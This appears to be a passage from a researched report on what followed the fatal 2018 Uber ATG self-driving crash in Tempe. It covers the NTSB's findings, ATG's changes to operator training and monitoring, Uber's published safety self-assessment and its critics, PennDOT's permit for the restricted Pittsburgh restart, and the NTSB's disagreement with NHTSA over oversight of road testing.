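The NTSB found that mission specialists must complete 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they drive a test car on the road, even manually, and further training before they use self-driving mode. The course covers distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres, communication between the two specialists, and the limits of both Volvo's system and ATG's. Specialists must pass written and driving tests, and ATG retests them every year. Former operators who became specialists had to do at least 30 extra hours.

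The old training course already lasted three weeks and ended with similar tests, so the new one was only a modest change. Rafaela Vasquez had passed the old course and completed the crash route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. The new lessons on distraction dealt with a real problem, but knowing the rules had not stopped Vasquez from using her phone.

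ATG made larger changes to working hours. Operators could previously drive for up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after 4.5. Mission specialists can now spend at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat and must take a break after two. ATG also introduced a medical examination similar to the one for commercial drivers and now enforces its drug-testing policy.

Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but they would probably not have prevented this crash. The NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was tired, and she had been on public roads for only 39 minutes.

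The new camera system addresses what went wrong more directly. It sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video and decides whether to act. AFP reported in *Uber resumes testing for autonomous cars in 'manual mode'* (2018) that ATG was already preparing to use a driver-monitoring system with an audible alert when it returned cars to the road under manual control in July 2018.

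Vasquez spent 34 percent of her time looking down while the car was moving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. The new camera would have sounded a chime then and alerted her supervisor, who might have had time to stop the drive. It would have been less useful just before the crash, because her last long glance began six seconds before impact and a chime several seconds later would have left her little time to react.

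### Automation complacency

The NTSB treated Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Researchers have found such complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulations of industrial plants, and the NTSB cited its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. The agency concluded from this research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures.

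According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But operators had to stay that attentive through hours of driving in which they seldom needed to do anything, a problem for anyone testing self-driving cars.

Vasquez streamed a programme for the whole trip, which complacency does not fully explain. The NTSB also called her long glance on the first lap "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". An analyst writing on Visual Expert criticised ATG more harshly than the NTSB did, arguing that ATG had almost unlimited time and huge resources to design safer tests but made matters worse by removing the co-pilot.

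The job is still monotonous, though ATG's new measures make it shorter, add a second person and catch some lapses sooner. The camera can detect where the pilot is looking, but a pilot can face the road and still be thinking about something else. The NTSB judged the second operator and the live monitoring a start on fixing ATG's weak oversight, but its report gives no figures on how often the new crews looked away or missed a hazard.

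In *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), his review of the company's published plan, the safety engineer Philip Koopman welcomed Uber's attention to mission specialists but warned that their job gets harder as the automation improves. If ATG's cars make fewer mistakes, the people inside will have fewer reminders to stay alert. Volvo's AEB is valuable partly because it does not depend on anyone in the car paying attention.

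## The published self-assessment and the restricted return in Pittsburgh

Uber published its voluntary safety self-assessment, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, on 2 November 2018, seven weeks before its cars began driving themselves on public roads again. Uber hoped the 70-page report would help it win approval to resume testing, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. In the self-assessment, Dara Khosrowshahi wrote that the best way to build trust was to provide "regular, consistent, accessible information" about the company's work.

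### What Uber promised

In guidance issued in September 2017, NHTSA had invited developers to write such reports. It did not require the reports, approve those it received, or publish any evaluation of them.

The NTSB's operations report lists the 12 topics the guidance covered. Five concern how the system drives: system safety (a design free of unreasonable risk), the operational design domain (the roads and conditions the developer intends the system to handle), detecting and responding to objects and events, the fallback if something fails (such as stopping safely), and validation methods. Three concern crashes: how well the car protects its occupants, what it does after a collision, and what data it records. The other four are the interface between people and the system, cybersecurity, education and training, and compliance with the law.

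Safety culture is not among NHTSA's 12 topics, although the NTSB traced ATG's failings in Tempe to it. NHTSA only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the person behind the wheel. ATG could probably have covered all 12 topics before the crash without changing how it supervised its operators.

*Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), a presentation for ATG, also listed Uber's own five principles as proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Roughly, a proficient car drives safely when everything works, and a fail-safe one stays safe when a part breaks. Continuous improvement means finding and fixing safety problems. A resilient car copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and a trustworthy company gives outsiders good reason to believe its claims. The failure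 in Tempe was one of proficiency, because the car reported no sensor or system faults on that trip and its software behaved as ATG had designed it to.

Uber promised to develop a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It was considering a notation that lays out the argument as a tree, with broad claims supported by narrower ones and the narrowest supported by evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its car reliably stops for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and support this with test results. A reviewer could then challenge the results or the reasoning that connects them to the claim.

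Uber also promised better ways to measure safety than miles driven and disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The NTSB later explained that a developer can reduce the number of disengagements by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations. In 2017, ATG had approached the research organisation RAND about a framework for measuring safety. RAND distinguished lagging measures, such as collisions, from leading measures, such as obeying traffic laws, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

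The Eno Center for Transportation noted that Uber cited RAND's work but did not fully develop a framework of its own. In the self-assessment, Uber said it wanted "tractable, credible metrics" but did not specify what result would show that a car was safe enough.

### Philip Koopman's assessment

Koopman, who lives in Pittsburgh, thought Uber had published perhaps the most thorough safety documents of any developer so far. He ranked any company that published a safety report in the top tenth for transparency, since about 90 percent had published nothing. He praised the emphasis on safety culture, the detailed account of mission specialists' duties and training, and the concrete goals for each of the five principles.

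Koopman was less impressed by the section on system safety, which he called mostly aspirational. Even where Uber was not explicitly discussing the future, it mainly described plans rather than what ATG could already do. He accepted this for the time being, provided that mission specialists could prevent accidents and the car always responded when they took over. But he could not tell how Uber would prove that its cars were safe without the specialists, other than by driving until failures became rare enough.

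Koopman's most serious technical criticism was of Uber's software development process. Uber's diagram of the process emphasised finding bugs through testing and fixing them. It showed no steps for requirements, architecture or design, and it included "peer review" without explaining what kind. Koopman knew of no industry in which that process would be enough for software that lives depend on, but he acknowledged that Uber might have been doing more than it published.

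ATG's original design did not account for jaywalking, which illustrates his point that software can pass every test of its requirements and still lack something its designers forgot to include in them.

Koopman found similar gaps elsewhere. Uber described how its cars recognised objects but not how it would validate that ability, apart from road tests and possibly simulations of scenes recorded on the road. The company said it would consider established standards for car electronics and software for a planned backup computer, but did not seem to say whether it did so for the main computer.

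Koopman also argued that no reasonable road-testing programme should expect a death, because a small fleet does not drive far enough. Uber's figures support him. In late 2017 the company boasted that its cars were driving 84,000 miles a week, which is about 4.4 million miles a year. American roads then had slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, a rate at which a fleet like Uber's would have one death in about 20 years. One death is too few to calculate a reliable rate for Uber, but Koopman thought it was enough reason to examine the company more closely than its competitors.

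Overall, he judged that the plans would make Uber's road tests about as safe as other developers'. He wanted Uber to publish regular reports on how well it was keeping its promises, and figures on how often mission specialists became distracted. He wanted an independent monitor inside the company and an outside advisory board with expertise in software safety.

### PennDOT's permission

The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) had no guidance on automated-vehicle testing when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash. It issued guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that developed it told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced them.

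From 1 August, PennDOT expected every developer to submit a "Notice of Testing", according to Informed Infrastructure's *PennDOT Issues Guidance for Increased Safety Oversight of Highly Automated Vehicles*. The developer had to identify its cars and drivers and confirm, among other things, that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions and trained the drivers. It also had to attach either a safety plan or a self-assessment written under NHTSA's guidance. Uber could therefore meet part of the state's requirements with the report it published in November.

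PennDOT's safety plan demanded more than a self-assessment on the failings that mattered in Tempe. It had to cover training in hazard perception and night driving, and measures against fatigue and inattention. NHTSA's guidance included little about how to do any of this. Two of the six developers that applied submitted a self-assessment instead of PennDOT's plan, but the NTSB does not name them.

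PennDOT described its policies as voluntary while it waited for the state legislature to give it permanent authority. A developer with a driver in the car did not need a permit, but all six developers testing in the state got one. PennDOT told the NTSB that they valued it as a stamp of approval. Uber needed that approval more than most after the Tempe death. Pennsylvania's Act 130 of 2022 made PennDOT the sole regulator of automated vehicles from July 2023.

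PennDOT reviewed the applications and asked all six developers for more documents or clarification before approving them. Arizona had not asked Uber for an application. But as the NTSB describes it, PennDOT reviewed paperwork rather than the cars or their software.

PennDOT's checks were weaker after approval. Twice a year, developers had to report their approximate mileage, where they had tested, and how many jobs and facilities they had created. These reports did not have to include collisions or how often mission specialists intervened, so PennDOT could not use them to judge whether testing was safe.

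The guidance also let PennDOT suspend or revoke permission if a car was involved in a death or serious injury, or if the NTSB was investigating its automated driving system. The NTSB was still investigating Uber's system when PennDOT authorised the company to test in a letter of 17 December 2018. PennDOT evidently did not consider the open investigation a reason to refuse.

### The restart on 20 December

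Uber's cars had been back on Pittsburgh's roads since July, but only with people driving them. Three days after PennDOT's letter, two cars started driving themselves on a loop near ATG's headquarters.

| | Tempe, March 2018 | Pittsburgh, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cars | 40 | 2 |
| Main route | 11.2 miles | 1 mile |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| People supervising each car | 1 | 2 |
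| Volvo's emergency braking in self-driving mode | Off | On |
| Passengers | None | None |

The lower speed made the tests much less dangerous, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph. The small fleet also reduced the public's exposure. Even if both cars had driven at 25 mph day and night, they would have covered only 8,400 miles a week, a tenth of what Uber claimed in late 2017. The ban on passengers changed little, since Uber had stopped carrying them in its test cars in November 2017.

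PennDOT asked for a second person only on roads with a speed limit above 25 mph, and even there it would consider a single driver with enhanced training. Uber went further by using two people, which the NTSB said could be considered cautious. By November 2019, though, every developer testing in Pennsylvania had two people in its cars.

The one-mile route also limited what ATG could learn. Its plan for improving the software depended on encountering unfamiliar situations and teaching the system to handle them, and familiar streets would present few. The loop was a better test of whether the new crews and software worked together than of whether the cars were ready for busier roads.

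The timing of the restart was its most contentious part. Reports in May 2018 had said that Uber would wait for the federal investigation to finish. Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, had also asked for this, and for a 25 mph limit on self-driving cars in the city. Uber kept to the 25 mph limit but restarted 11 months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Peduto had little power to stop it, because under PennDOT's guidance a city could only ask the department to restrict testing.

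Uber had some reason not to wait. NTSB investigators had been telling ATG about safety problems as they found them, and their final report contained only one recommendation to ATG, which was to finish its safety management system.

People outside Uber did not have the information the company had. The NTSB had published only preliminary findings by December 2018, and the public did not learn for almost another year that ATG's software had made no allowance for jaywalking. If Uber had waited for the full findings, PennDOT and Pittsburgh residents could have compared its promises with an independent account of what went wrong.

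### Later testing and the sale to Aurora

Uber was still testing only on the one-mile loop when the NTSB completed its report in November 2019. The NTSB called this limit self-imposed. The limit was cautious, but after 11 months Uber had not yet shown that its changes worked at higher speeds or on more complicated roads. In February 2020 California gave Uber a new testing permit to replace the one it had let lapse after the crash.

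Uber had a mixed record of keeping its promises. In June 2019, six months after the restart, Kenner, ATG's director of product safety engineering, said the company was still developing its safety case. The outside advisory board was in place by August 2020, when Uber updated its self-assessment.

Bloomberg reported that Uber again pledged in that update to make more safety information public, almost two years after Khosrowshahi had promised to release it regularly. The new pledge followed the NTSB's criticism of the company's safety culture, which may have done more to prompt it than the original promise.

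Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Nat Beuse, ATG's head of safety, took charge of safety at Aurora, which later built its own safety case around the same five principles. ATG's safety work therefore continued in some form, but Uber no longer had its own self-driving programme where it could keep its promises.

### The NTSB's dispute with NHTSA

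In its final report, the NTSB argued that self-assessments could protect the public only if developers had to submit them and somebody evaluated them. By then 16 companies had sent one to NHTSA, while California alone had issued permits to 62 developers. The self-assessments varied widely in the subjects they covered and in detail.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing an unfinished automated driving system on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate each assessment continually and decide whether the developer had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of the operator. In July 2018, PennDOT had similarly urged NHTSA to make its safety checklist mandatory. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote separately that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second".

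NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter of 6 March. James Owens, its acting administrator, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate this kind of information from a safety perspective. He thought the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest" way to improve transparency and safety, and said NHTSA would reconsider when there was more consensus.

Owens had a point about the technology. There was no accepted way to measure whether an automated driving system recognises people well enough, and NHTSA's approval of a self-assessment might have given the public false confidence. The NTSB acknowledged this difficulty, but it was asking NHTSA to judge whether a road test had reasonable safeguards, which is easier. An agency can ask whether anyone checks that the operator is watching the road without measuring how well the software detects people.

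PennDOT was already asking developers such questions, which suggests that NHTSA could have done the same. It is less certain whether asking them makes testing safer, because the NTSB found no comprehensive studies of how well state rules worked.

Owens asked the NTSB to classify NHTSA's response as acceptable. In *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB instead listed both recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response". It listed its recommendation to ATG as "Open—Acceptable Response", meaning the NTSB was satisfied with ATG's progress but the safety management system was unfinished.

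The NTSB also criticised a newer NHTSA scheme in which developers voluntarily share information about their tests. The board found that developers largely ignored the guidelines and that their reports generally contained no technical or safety-relevant information.

NHTSA has since taken some steps towards closer oversight. In 2021 it began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, though it learns of a danger from these reports only after a collision. In *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, it later proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. NHTSA has now withdrawn the proposal, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

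NHTSA's rule-making in 2026 has largely concerned how companies may build cars without manual controls. For example, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a rule proposed in March, would let such cars omit the display showing which gear they are in. Sidley reported that the agency also plans to ask for public comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving, the problem Owens gave as his reason for declining in 2020. In Congress, Representative Bob Latta drafted the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

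NHTSA still lists both of the NTSB's recommendations as open. Federal rules therefore still allow a company to test an unfinished system on public roads without submitting a self-assessment, as Uber did in Tempe.
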